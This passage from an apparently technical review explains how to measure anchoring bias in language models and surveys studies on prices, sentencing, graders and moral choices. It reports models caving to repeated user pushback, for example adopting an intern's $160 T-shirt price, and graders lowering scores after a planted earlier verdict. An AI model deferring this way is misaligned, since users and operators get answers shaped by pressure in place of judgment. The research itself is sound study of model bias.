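As with pairwise choices, ten runs of a single offer may not reveal an effect of this size. With these coefficients and an offer of about 97 injuries, ten runs per anchor would typically give seven acceptances after the low anchor and three after the high one. But if the anchor had no effect and the model accepted the offer half the time, a gap of at least four acceptances would still appear about once in nine tests. Fitting all the offers together helps, as do more runs. The offers also have to extend well beyond the control indifference point in both directions, or the shifted indifference points will fall outside the range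 tested.

The control runs have no anchor and therefore no value of $\ln A$. Entering zero would treat the control prompt as if it had mentioned the number 1, because $\ln 1 = 0$. It is better to fit a separate curve to the control runs and read their indifference point from it. Fitting separate curves for the low and high anchors is also a useful check, because the formula assumes that an anchor shifts the curve sideways without changing its steepness. If an anchor also makes the model less sensitive to the number of injuries, a single power no longer describes the effect. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the power can become enormous for the same reason that the value of hotel club access did.

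### Scores on a bounded scale

Many anchoring results for language models come from tests in which the answer has a fixed minimum and maximum. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely reused example, a benchmark of 30,000 tests covering 30 biases in managerial decisions. In the anchoring tests, a manager must allocate a resource, such as a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control prompt, the model chooses a level from eleven options, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. In the treatment prompt, this choice follows a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than, for example, 87 percent. The anchor varies from test to test, and the rest of the situation contains no numbers.

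Their general score compares the control answer $a_1$ and the treatment answer $a_2$ with reference values $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$m = k\cdot\frac{|a_1-y_1|-|a_2-y_2|}{\max(|a_1-y_1|,\,|a_2-y_2|)}$$

Here $k$ is 1 or −1 and sets which direction counts as bias. Dividing by the larger distance keeps the score between −1 and 1. If both reference values equal the anchor, the score measures how much closer the treatment answer is to the anchor than the control answer is. Malberg and colleagues most often set the reference values to zero in the benchmark, which reduces the score to $k(a_1-a_2)/\max(a_1,a_2)$.

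Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took five of the benchmark's anchoring items and scored them differently, dividing the average shift by the length of the scale. The formulas can disagree a great deal. Suppose a model chooses 50 percent in the control condition and 70 percent after an anchor of 87:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan's | 20/100 | 0.20 |
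| Malberg and colleagues', reference values of zero | 20/70 | 0.29 |
| Malberg and colleagues', anchor as reference value | (37 − 17)/37 | 0.54 |
| Linear anchoring index, high side | 20/37 | 0.54 |
| Log anchoring index, high side | ln(70/50)/ln(87/50) | 0.61 |

The version that uses the anchor as the reference value equals the one-sided linear index whenever the treatment answer lies between the control answer and the anchor. The scores in the first two rows don't account for how far away the anchor was, so a shift of 20 points counts the same whether the anchor was 87 or 60.

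Malberg and colleagues found an average anchoring score of 0.39 across 20 models, all since superseded, with scores ranging from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Kraishan's average for seven newer models was 0.16, which means a shift of about 16 percentage points towards the anchor. These averages don't show that newer models are less than half as susceptible, because the formulas differ and Kraishan used only five items. Neither score carries over directly to an open question about injuries, because the answers have no maximum and the scale therefore has no fixed length.

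### What can spoil the result

Two anchors are enough to calculate an overall index, but a control condition is needed to show how each anchor changed the answers. Suppose the medians are 120 with an anchor of 20 and 180 with an anchor of 500. The log index is 0.13, which looks like weak anchoring. But if the control median is 100, the low anchor raised the answer and has an index of −0.11, while the high anchor has an index of 0.37. Perhaps the added sentence pushed all the answers up, which could not be detected without a control.

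Errors in extracting answers can also look like anchoring. A reply such as "The suggested 500 seems too high, so I'd say 100" contains two numbers, and a program that records the first one will record the anchor. If this happens in 10 percent of replies, and the model otherwise always answers 100, the averages with anchors of 20 and 500 will be 92 and 140. The linear index calculated from those averages is 0.10, even though the model ignores the anchor. Medians resist this error as long as it is rare. It is safer to have the model put its answer on the last line in a fixed format, as Jhang did, and to read only that line.

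Kraishan's program accepted only numbers that matched one of the answer options, so that it wouldn't count a number repeated from the prompt as an answer. Kraishan excluded 7.2 percent of the replies from one model, Qwen3-Instruct, because they gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number. Most of these replies were to the anchoring items. Option numbers can easily be confused with quantities. On the benchmark's scale, for example, option 10 stands for 90 percent, so a reply of "10" could mean either 10 percent or 90 percent.

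Some models may give the anchor itself as their answer. An average shift of a third of the way toward the anchor could mean that every reply moved part of the way, or that a third of the replies matched the anchor and the rest didn't move. Counting the replies that exactly equal the anchor distinguishes these two cases.

Refusals distort the result when they are more common in one condition than in another. Suppose the model answers 100 injuries in 60 of 100 control runs and 300 in the other 40, for a median of 100. A high anchor then makes it refuse in 30 of the 60 runs where it would have said 100, and changes nothing else. Of the 70 remaining answers, 40 are 300, so the median triples even though no answer moved towards the anchor. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* avoids this by telling the model that it cannot refuse and must at least give an estimate. That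 is acceptable if the instruction appears in every condition, but a refusal to answer a moral question may be informative, so it is better to count refusals by condition first. Asking again until the model gives a number can also hide the difference in refusals, so retries need the same care.

A model that often fails to answer can look unbiased. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had an anchoring score of only 0.15, but it failed to choose an option in 33 percent of tests across the benchmark. Choosing options at random gave an average score of zero. A low score therefore indicates resistance to anchors only if the model's control answers are reasonably stable and respond to things that should matter, such as the severity of the injuries.

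Researchers can easily overstate their certainty by treating repeated samples as separate items. A thousand runs of the road-safety dilemma give a precise estimate for that dilemma but almost no information about others. Suppose six dilemmas have log indices of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60. The average is 0.34, and the 95 percent confidence interval based on six items runs from about 0.16 to 0.52. More runs per dilemma would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between dilemmas.

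Kraishan made 12,350 calls in total but treated the five anchoring items as five observations. On that basis, adding an instruction meant to weaken anchoring did not produce a statistically significant reduction (p = 0.057), although the confidence interval for the reduction excluded zero when calculated across all combinations of model, item and setting.

An anchor outside the permitted answers limits how high the index can go. If the control median is 100, the anchor is 500 and the highest permitted answer is 200, the log index on the high side can't exceed $\ln 2/\ln 5$, or about 0.43. Owusu and colleagues avoided this problem by including both anchors among the nine answer options in the control and anchored versions. They also averaged over 20 random orders of the options.

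Even an anchor test without mistakes involves many design choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) calculated the anchoring index for 2,430 versions of a test of factual estimates. The versions combined nine models, five questions, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of introducing the anchor, three system prompts and two rules for outliers. The index ranged from below 0 to above 1, while for people it is typically 0.3 to 0.6. Vaccaro concludes that a researcher could pick versions to support almost any claim about anchoring, and argues that researchers should fix their choices in advance.

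The danger is real, but the measurement may be less arbitrary than the range suggests. Each index came from one model and one question, and susceptibility to anchors can differ between models and between questions. Differences between outlier rules are more worrying because they come from treating the same answers differently.

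## What tests have found on prices, sentences and moral choices

Most anchoring experiments on language models, including Vaccaro's, use factual questions. A smaller group uses questions with no correct answer, usually about prices. These are more relevant to exchange rates, because a price is the rate at which someone trades a good for money.

### Willingness to pay

Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, repeated the social security experiment of Ariely and colleagues with 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all since superseded. The products were six Amazon bestsellers, including coffee pods, a docking station and a weighted vest, listed at between $42 and $65. In the high-anchor version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) told the model that its social security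 number was 987-65-4395. The user's first question was whether the model would pay a price matching the number's final two digits, which here meant $95. After the model answered, the user asked for the most it would pay. In the low-anchor version, the number ended in 15. The control version had no social security number, and its first question named no price. Wadi and Fredette aimed for 100 conversations per model, product and version, and collected about 27,900 answers.

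The average willingness to pay was $46.33 in the control version, $30.64 after the low anchor and $77.95 after the high one. Dividing the $47 gap between the anchored answers by the $80 gap between the anchors gives a linear anchoring index of 0.59. This means each extra dollar in the anchor added 59 cents to the answer on average, compared with the 19 to 26 cents that Yoon and colleagues found in students.

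A few very large answers make these averages less reliable than the sample size suggests. The answers for the docking station had a standard deviation of $207. That is impossible if every answer lies between $0 and $95, so some must have been far higher. Wadi and Fredette analysed means, but medians would have been less affected by such answers.

They also compared models with people by correlating the anchor with the answer. The correlation averaged 0.70 for the models and was 0.39 in the original experiment, so they concluded that models are more susceptible. But a correlation depends on how much the answers vary as well as on how far the anchor moves them, and repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from 55 different students. A model that always gave $46 after the low anchor and $47 after the high one would have a correlation of 1. The comparison in cents per dollar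 is fairer, and it also suggests that models are more susceptible.

The anchor's effect differed greatly between models. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations above 0.99, while the anchor hardly affected Llama 2 70B, which had a correlation of 0.02. GPT-4.1 nano's correlation was also close to zero, but the distance between its replies and the list price had a standard deviation of $240, so a few extreme replies could have hidden an effect.

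Some of the models with high correlations may have just repeated the anchor. A model that always answered with the anchor, $95 or $15, would miss the list price by about $40 on average in both anchored versions. Llama 3.3 70B missed it by $34 on average across those two versions and the one without an anchor, roughly as expected if it usually repeated the anchor and did somewhat better without one.

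This also casts doubt on the paper's claim that newer models are worse at pricing. Llama 3 70B missed the list price by $33 and Llama 2 70B by $18, but two-thirds of those answers came from anchored versions of the prompt. Llama 2 may look more accurate mainly because the social security number had little effect on its answers.

The model's first answer stays in the conversation, so the anchor can also influence the maximum through that answer. A model that has just agreed to buy coffee pods for $95 can't consistently give a maximum of $50. Ariely and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the effect in people, with the first decision serving as a precedent. Consistency doesn't explain the drop after the low anchor, though, since a model that has agreed to pay $15 can still give any higher maximum.

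The high anchor moved the average twice as far in dollars as the low one, partly because it was farther from the control answer. The linear index, which accounts for distance, is 0.65 for the high anchor and 0.50 for the low one. On a log scale the gap is wider, at 0.72 and 0.37. Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors affect models more than low ones in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*.

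### A launch price for a smartwatch

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) tested five models on a single business decision, the launch price of a new smartwatch. Each model answered 20 times with a low anchor and 20 times with a high one. The anchoring index was 13.12 percent for GPT-4o and 5.67 percent for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price in every run, regardless of the anchor.

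These percentages are hard to compare with other results because the study's abstract gives neither the formula for the index nor the two anchor prices. If the index is Jacowitz and Kahneman's, the figures correspond to 0.13 and 0.06, far below the 0.59 for Wadi and Fredette's models. That index divides the shift in answers by the distance between the anchors, but some researchers divide it by something else. If a model answered $200 after an anchor of $100 and $226 after an anchor of $500, the difference would be 13 percent of the lower answer but only 6.5 percent of the distance between the anchors.

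The unchanged answers from three models are weaker evidence against anchoring than they seem. Twenty identical answers contain little more information than one, and companies tend to price watches at a few familiar points such as $249 or $299. An anchor could make $299 more likely without making it the most likely answer, and the model would still give $249 every time.

### Prices suggested to an adviser

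Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to act as a senior pricing strategist and set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12 and put competing shirts into three price bands: $10–35 for fast fashion, $40–95 for premium basics and $100–180 for luxury basics. They followed the brief with a sentence suggesting a price, such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price." They tested seven sources for the suggestion, including a colleague, the user's manager, the consultancy McKinsey and another language model. They combined each source with eight suggested prices and ran each combination 300 times per model.

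Without a suggestion, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58. The moderate suggestions were 20 or 55 percent above or below each model's median, and the extreme suggestions were the same for both models. The table shows the average shift across all seven sources and the one-sided linear index, measured from the average control price.

| Suggestion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Index | GPT-5.4 Mini | Index |
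|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below unit cost | $10: −$0.91 | 0.02 | $10: −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| 55% below median | $30: −$4.35 | 0.13 | $26: −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| 20% below median | $52: −$5.38 | 0.46 | $47: −$4.51 | 0.45 |
| 20% above median | $78: +$6.41 | 0.45 | $70: +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| 55% above median | $100: +$5.40 | 0.15 | $90: +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| Luxury price | $160: +$5.20 | 0.05 | $160: +$12.74 | 0.12 |
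| Absurd price | $1,000: +$0.48 | 0.00 | $1,000: +$5.55 | 0.01 |

Both models moved almost halfway or more towards suggested prices close to their own, and a much smaller part of the way towards distant ones. GPT's largest shift in dollars came when the suggested price was $90. The same model can therefore have an index of 0.88 or 0.01, depending on the anchor the researcher picks.

Some of GPT's shift came from the added sentence, not the number. When the suggestion was $58, GPT's own median, its average price still rose by $3.55. When the $58 came from an intern, the average rose by $6.07 to about $63, which is higher than a pull towards $58 could take it. Perhaps the model took an intern's figure as a sign that the right price was higher. Comparing the $47 and $70 suggestions with each other removes most of this effect and gives an index of 0.69 for GPT and 0.45 for Claude.

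The size of the shift also depended on who made the suggestion. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey. A suggestion of $70 raised GPT's price by about $11 or $12, whoever made it, but at $90 the increase ranged from $12.94 for the intern to $21.28 for McKinsey.

Timing had the largest effect. In another version, the model first recommended a price on its own. The user then asked whether it was sure and added the sentence suggesting a price. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated the suggestion up to four more times in stronger terms.

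When the suggested price was $52, Claude gave exactly that price after one challenge in 99.6 percent of conversations, and at $78 it did so in 97.5 percent. At $160 the share was only 12.6 percent after one challenge, but it rose to 83.4 percent by the end of the conversation. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 and then switched to $160 because an intern had suggested it, explaining that the shirt belonged in the luxury band. GPT was more resistant. It adopted a suggested price 20 percent above its median in 32 percent of conversations after one challenge and 68 percent by the end, and it never adopted $160. Neither model ever adopted $1,000.

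These jumps can't be attributed to the number alone, because "Are you sure?" itself signals that the user is unhappy with the answer. They do show that a suggestion made after the first answer can affect the model's answer far more than the same suggestion made before it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found anchoring in simulated price negotiations, where offers are likewise made during a conversation.

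Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made the brief less informative, replacing exact costs with ranges in one version and leaving out the target margin and the cost of winning a customer in another. The effects hardly changed. But these versions used only suggestions at the median and 20 percent either side of it, so they don't show whether a model with less information would also accept $160 or $1,000. The range of influential anchors could be much wider for a question about injuries and deaths, which has no unit cost or price band to make a suggestion of 10,000 look absurd.

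The experiment produced more than 350,000 recommendations, but all of them were for one T-shirt. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, and dropped it because its answers were unstable. Gemini showed little or no systematic response to the suggested prices, so the main results, which cover only the other two models, probably overstate how similarly models respond to them.

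### A dice throw before a prison sentence

The anchors so far were all presented as possible prices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested an incidental number instead. The study used Jev, a model that returns ratings and probabilities for other software to use instead of writing text. Each prompt said that someone had tossed two dice, gave their sum, and then described the same shoplifting case. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 and calculated the average sentence implied by Jev's probabilities.

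Jev's implied sentence was 6.25 months after a dice sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9, a difference of about nine days. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues with the same sums, people's average sentence rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months. The linear index is 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for people. The tests weren't identical, since the people threw the dice themselves, but the effect on Jev is clearly much smaller.

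The implied sentence fell slightly as the dice sum rose from 2 to 4 and generally increased only from 5 onwards, whereas a simple pull towards the number would make it rise throughout. There was no version without the dice, so the results can't show whether low sums shortened the sentence or high ones lengthened it.

The dice shifted Jev's answers only slightly, even though it was very uncertain about the sentence. Its confidence, which would be 100 percent if it put all its probability on one sentence, never averaged more than 17.6 percent for any dice sum. The small shift fits the evidence from people that a number has little influence when nobody has to compare it with the answer. Still, this result comes from one case and one unusual model.

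The probabilities made the shift easy to detect. A model that answers in whole months might have given six months after every throw, just as three of the models in the smartwatch test always gave the same price. In Imperatrice and colleagues' tests of other biases, changing the prompt sometimes moved Jev's probabilities substantially without changing its answer.

### Earlier scores shown to graders

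Companies often use language models to grade text, and the grading prompt may include a score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. One version of the prompt gave no history, a second said the text was a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine. They attempted 192,000 calls in total.

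The full history lowered the average grade by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the prompt that gave no history. The drop was only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B and indistinguishable from zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Even a small drop can change the decision when a grade is near the acceptance threshold. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

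Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring but add that they haven't isolated the effect of the number. The earlier score was always a failing grade, and it came with an attempt number and a changed layout. A model might mark a text down because someone had already rejected it, whatever the exact score.

GPT-4.1's grade for one piece of creative writing depended mostly on whether the prompt included an earlier score, not on how high that score was. The average grade was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision and 4.36 with the full history, which included the earlier score. The full history made it almost certain that the grade would begin with a 4 instead of a 5, but raising the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 didn't change that probability. For one summary, the size of the earlier score did matter, and GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 points for every additional point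 in it. The anchor and the answer are on the same scale, so this is a linear anchoring index of 0.27.

An earlier verdict can also influence a model even if it contains no number. Researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 222 marketing messages that another model had wrongly classified for compliance with company rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of the errors when the prompt left out the earlier label, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included it.

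An anchor test on moral trade-offs could have the same problem. If the prompt mentions that an ethics committee settled on 200 injuries per death, the model may respond to the 200, to the committee or to the fact that somebody has already decided. Testing both low and high numbers from the same committee would help separate these effects. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only scores below 4, so they can't show whether a high earlier score would have raised the grades.

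### Moral choices

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes language models' moral decisions. The distractors are short emotional texts and images, not numbers. A text might describe a foul smell (negative), getting ready for work (neutral) or a pleasant picnic (positive). The researchers used ten texts of each kind and removed extreme ones, such as a death in the family, because these could reasonably excuse someone from a duty.

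Shaw and colleagues placed the texts before 1,367 short scenarios from an existing collection, each with two possible actions. About half have an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver. The rest are real dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. They offered the actions in both orders and calculated the probability that a model would choose the action that followed a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

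Negative texts made every model less likely to follow the rule, though not always significantly. The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, which was on average more than 30 percentage points less likely to follow the rule in the *easy* scenarios when the prompt contained a negative text than when it contained no extra text. When negative texts were compared with neutral ones, the largest average drop in the easy scenarios was only a little over 10 points. All three kinds of text made Llama less likely to follow the rule, so a large part of its drop came from having any additional story in the prompt.

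The same researchers found similar changes when models judged other people's behaviour. In 500 everyday situations, negative texts raised Qwen3 4B's likelihood of calling an action wrong by more than 20 points. The effects were less consistent in 250 longer stories from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The texts had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's judgments in either set. The images had weaker effects than the texts.

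Shaw and colleagues' results can't be converted into changes in an exchange rate, because their scenarios don't vary the amounts at stake. Emotional texts also provide little evidence about the effect of numbers, because a bad smell might make unkind behaviour seem more natural in the story, whereas a room number is unlikely to.

An October 2026 keyword search of preprints found no experiment that changes an irrelevant number and measures a moral exchange rate. Such an experiment may still exist, because a single search can easily miss a study, particularly one that uses other terms for anchors or trade-offs.

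The search found work on parts of the problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two situations is morally worse. It notes that small changes to a prompt can alter such judgments but leaves a full study of prompt design to later work. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) varies the loss that honesty would bring in a dilemma. That loss is one side of the trade-off, so it isn't an anchor. The study also presents each dilemma alone, so it doesn't test whether the losses in earlier dilemmas affect later answers.

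Two other studies provide most of the methods needed for an experiment on anchors in dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, wrote instructions for changing only one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day. The same instructions could be used to change a room number. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how marketing cues influence models that shop for a user, and expresses each cue's influence as the extra price it can offset. An anchor's effect on a dilemma could similarly be expressed as the number of additional injuries a model would have to prevent before it gave up preventing one death.

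## When the effect is strong, and when following the number is reasonable

Without experiments on moral exchange rates themselves, the best way to predict how an anchor would affect them is to find out what makes anchoring stronger or weaker on other questions. A shift toward the anchor can be reasonable, though, depending on where the number came from. If a model raises its answer from 100 injuries per death to 200 after a dice throw, that is a mistake, but the same change may be reasonable after an experienced road-safety official suggests 500.

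### How far a suggestion should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, can tell these cases apart. Suppose a model thinks the right number is around 100, and its uncertainty forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that it considers 50 exactly as likely as 200. Someone then suggests 500. If the model assumes that this person's errors also follow a bell curve on the log scale, its new median should be

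$$R = 100\left(\frac{500}{100}\right)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the model's uncertainty, $\sigma_s$ is the spread of the source's errors, and $w$ is the weight the model should give the suggestion.

| Where the 500 comes from | Weight | Justified answer |
|---|---|---|
| A source with half the model's spread | 0.8 | 362 |
| A source with the same spread | 0.5 | 224 |
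| A source with twice the spread | 0.2 | 138 |
| A random draw | 0 | 100 |

The weight equals the one-sided log anchoring index, because both measure how far the answer moves from 100 towards 500 on a log scale. Researchers can therefore read the index as a degree of trust in the suggested number. An index of 0.34 after the official's suggestion corresponds to assuming that the official's errors are about 1.4 times as spread out as the model's own uncertainty, which sounds sensible. The same index after a dice throw is an error, because a dice throw deserves no trust.

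The formula assumes that the source adds something new. If the official took the 500 from the same reports that the model learned from, giving it full weight would count those reports twice. The formula also gives every suggestion from the same source the same weight, however far away it is. In the T-shirt experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini had an index of 0.88 for a suggested price of $70 and 0.01 for $1,000. This drop can be rational, since anyone who suspects a joke or a misplaced decimal point should disregard the $1,000 almost completely.

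Whether a model's use of a number is reasonable depends on the information in its prompt, even if the researchers knew that information was false. The earlier scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' grading test were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine, so a model relying on the prompt had some reason to lower its grade. However, the score was for an earlier draft, so it deserved less weight than a second opinion on the same text would have.

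The standard is harder to apply to an exchange rate because there may be no correct rate to judge the source against. If a user asks which rate would fit a transport department's past decisions, the department's old figure is excellent evidence. If a researcher wants to know how the model itself values injuries and deaths, the same figure describes someone else's values, and philosophers disagree about whether other people's moral judgments are evidence of what is right. So a researcher who finds an index of 0.3 for a suggested anchor can't call it bias without saying what the index should have been. If the anchor is a random number, the index should be zero on any of these views.

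The formula also predicts that the less a model knows, and so the larger $\sigma_0$ is, the more it should follow any source that might be informative. A sensible reasoner would therefore also show a large effect on difficult questions.

### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions at the two extremes of what it could know. Some asked for general-knowledge quantities, and others asked about invented commodities, which the model could not have read about. Half of the prompts said this was a study of anchoring bias, and the rest presented the questions as a routine estimation exercise. Bose also varied whether the prompt described the model as agreeable, as sceptical, or not at all. Each of the twelve combinations had 150 to 160 answers, from a small set of questions repeated 20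 times.

For known facts, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations. For invented quantities it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor as its answer. Bose puts the usual figure for people at about 0.49.

The result for invented quantities looks like extreme bias, and Bose called the pattern mechanical in earlier drafts. The published version gives equal weight to a second reading, that using the anchor as the estimate was arguably rational because it was the only information in the prompt. Bayes' rule supports this reading, because a model with no knowledge of its own has a very large $\sigma_0$, so the weight on any informative number approaches 1. Even a question about whether a commodity's output is above or below 5,000 tonnes suggests that 5,000 isn't a ridiculous figure. But this wouldn't justify using a number that the prompt described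 as the result of a dice throw, because that number carries no information about the quantity.

The zero for known facts is a median, so it would stay at exactly zero even if the anchor had moved almost half of the answers towards itself. Medians are still a good choice here because 3 to 4 percent of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor.

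Telling the model that it was in an anchoring study did not weaken the effect. In prompts without a personality description, the median index for invented quantities was 0.95 in the routine version and 1.01 in the version that mentioned the study. This makes it unlikely that the model was acting out an experiment it had read about. It does seem to have done that in a different test, in which it judged the length of lines after five other participants had all given the same wrong answer. It never gave their answer when the prompt presented this as an ordinary task, but did so in 83 percent of trials when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment.

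This leaves out questions where a model knows something but not enough. People rely partly on an anchor in that situation, and Bose has not yet run questions graded by how much the model knows. A question about injuries and deaths is probably of this kind. A model has read a great deal about both, including figures that governments use to compare them, but nothing that settles the answer.

### Confidence and accuracy

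Owusu and Feldman looked at this middle range by measuring how sure a model was before it saw an anchor. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 50 factual questions. In one prompt, the machine stopped on 64 or 79, and the question was how old Gandhi was when he died. They calculated how much probability the model gave to each of nine possible answers.

They tested six small open models, three each from the Llama and Qwen families. Each family had a base version, trained only to predict text; an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests; and a distilled version, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured certainty as the probability of the model's most likely answer in the control condition, and the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved between answers.

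Models moved less when they were more certain, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of certainty (p = 0.001). Once the analysis included certainty, the accuracy of the model's estimate made no significant difference (p = 0.48). Confident models resisted the slot machine about as well whether their estimates were right or wrong. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

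This is useful for exchange rates because certainty, unlike accuracy, can be measured on questions with no correct answer. A researcher who can't see the model's probabilities could estimate its certainty by counting how often the most common answer comes up in the control runs.

Part of the link is arithmetic, however. Suppose there are two possible answers and an anchor lowers the log odds of the first by 1. If the model originally gave that answer a probability of 50 percent, the probability falls to 27 percent, a drop of 23 points. If it started at 95 percent, it falls to 87 percent, a drop of less than 8 points. The confident model's answers are more stable, but that doesn't mean it treats the slot machine as irrelevant, because the anchor shifts the log odds by the same amount in both cases.

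Owusu and Feldman also conclude that post-training, meaning any training after the base stage, strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pooled the models, the link was almost absent in the base versions (p = 0.54) and significantly stronger in the others. The results for individual models are less tidy:

| Version | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −5.5 | −2.3 |
| Instruction-tuned | −5.3 | −8.4 |
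| Distilled | −6.6 | −1.7 |

*Change in the probability moved by the anchor, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of certainty.*

Instruction tuning made the link much stronger in Qwen and left it unchanged in Llama, and the distilled Qwen model had the weakest link of all six models. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express confidence on different scales, which would obscure the link when their results are pooled. If so, post-training may mainly make certainty easier to compare between models. Someone studying a single model could use certainty whether or not that model had been post-trained.

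High anchors had a larger effect than low ones, particularly at medium levels of certainty. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the estimate for 78 to 86 percent of questions, but low anchors lowered it for only 50 to 64 percent, when chance alone would produce 50 percent.

However, the control condition was the plain question, so the wording of the slot-machine sentence could have made high anchors look stronger. Owusu and colleagues used matched control prompts in their later study and found only a small difference between high and low anchors for the base models. Qwen's answers moved by 11 percent of the answer range after a low anchor and 13 percent after a high one, while Llama's moved by about 4 percent after either. The instruction-tuned Llama model's answers moved further after the low anchor. The evidence that high anchors have a stronger effect is therefore weaker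 than the evidence for the effect of certainty.

### Random numbers and trusted sources

Experiment A in Jhang's study comes closest to separating bias from reasonable trust, because it presents the same wrong number once as random and once as coming from a reliable source. It used 50 factual questions, with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. Jhang also compared a direct format, in which the model gave one number, with a format in which it gave five estimates with a weight for each and a program calculated the weighted average.

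The table shows the average log anchoring index. The figures for the reliable source and the five-estimate format come from adding up the differences Jhang reports, so they are approximate where an answer was missing.

| Model | Random, direct | Reliable source, direct | Random, five estimates | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
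| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were close to what Bayes' rule implies. The random numbers had almost no effect, with 95 percent intervals that reach no higher than 0.09 for GPT and 0.10 for Claude. The answers moved nearly halfway to the reliable source's number, which would be right if the models treated that source as about as trustworthy as their own memory.

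But the models probably knew many of the answers already. In a preliminary round with ten other questions, Jhang judged that GPT knew the true value in 80 percent of its unanchored answers and Claude in 70 percent. If the main questions were similar, the models can't have ignored the source whenever they knew better, because they would then have had to overshoot the anchor on the remaining questions to reach the averages in the table. It is more likely that they sometimes gave up a correct answer because the prompt called a wrong one reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash knew about as many answers but deferred to the source much less, especially with more reasoning.

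Jhang treated the results for GPT and both Gemini settings as descriptive and did not test them formally, because these models could already answer so many of the questions correctly. The test for Claude found no significant effect of random numbers. Jhang also notes that the comparison between sources measures how models respond to a label, not how accurate they are, and that ignoring both anchors may be reasonable when a model can already answer the question correctly.

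The last two rows of the table are too imprecise to interpret. The interval for Qwen's direct answers after random numbers runs from −0.23 to 2.23, and for gpt-oss-120b it runs from −0.94 to 0.98. With anchors this close together, a single answer twice as high as usual changes a question's index by 0.85, and in the main analysis each model answered each version of a question only once. The apparent benefit of five estimates for Qwen and the apparent harm for gpt-oss-120b could both be chance. For GPT and Claude, random numbers had so little effect in the direct format that five estimates could hardly reduce it.

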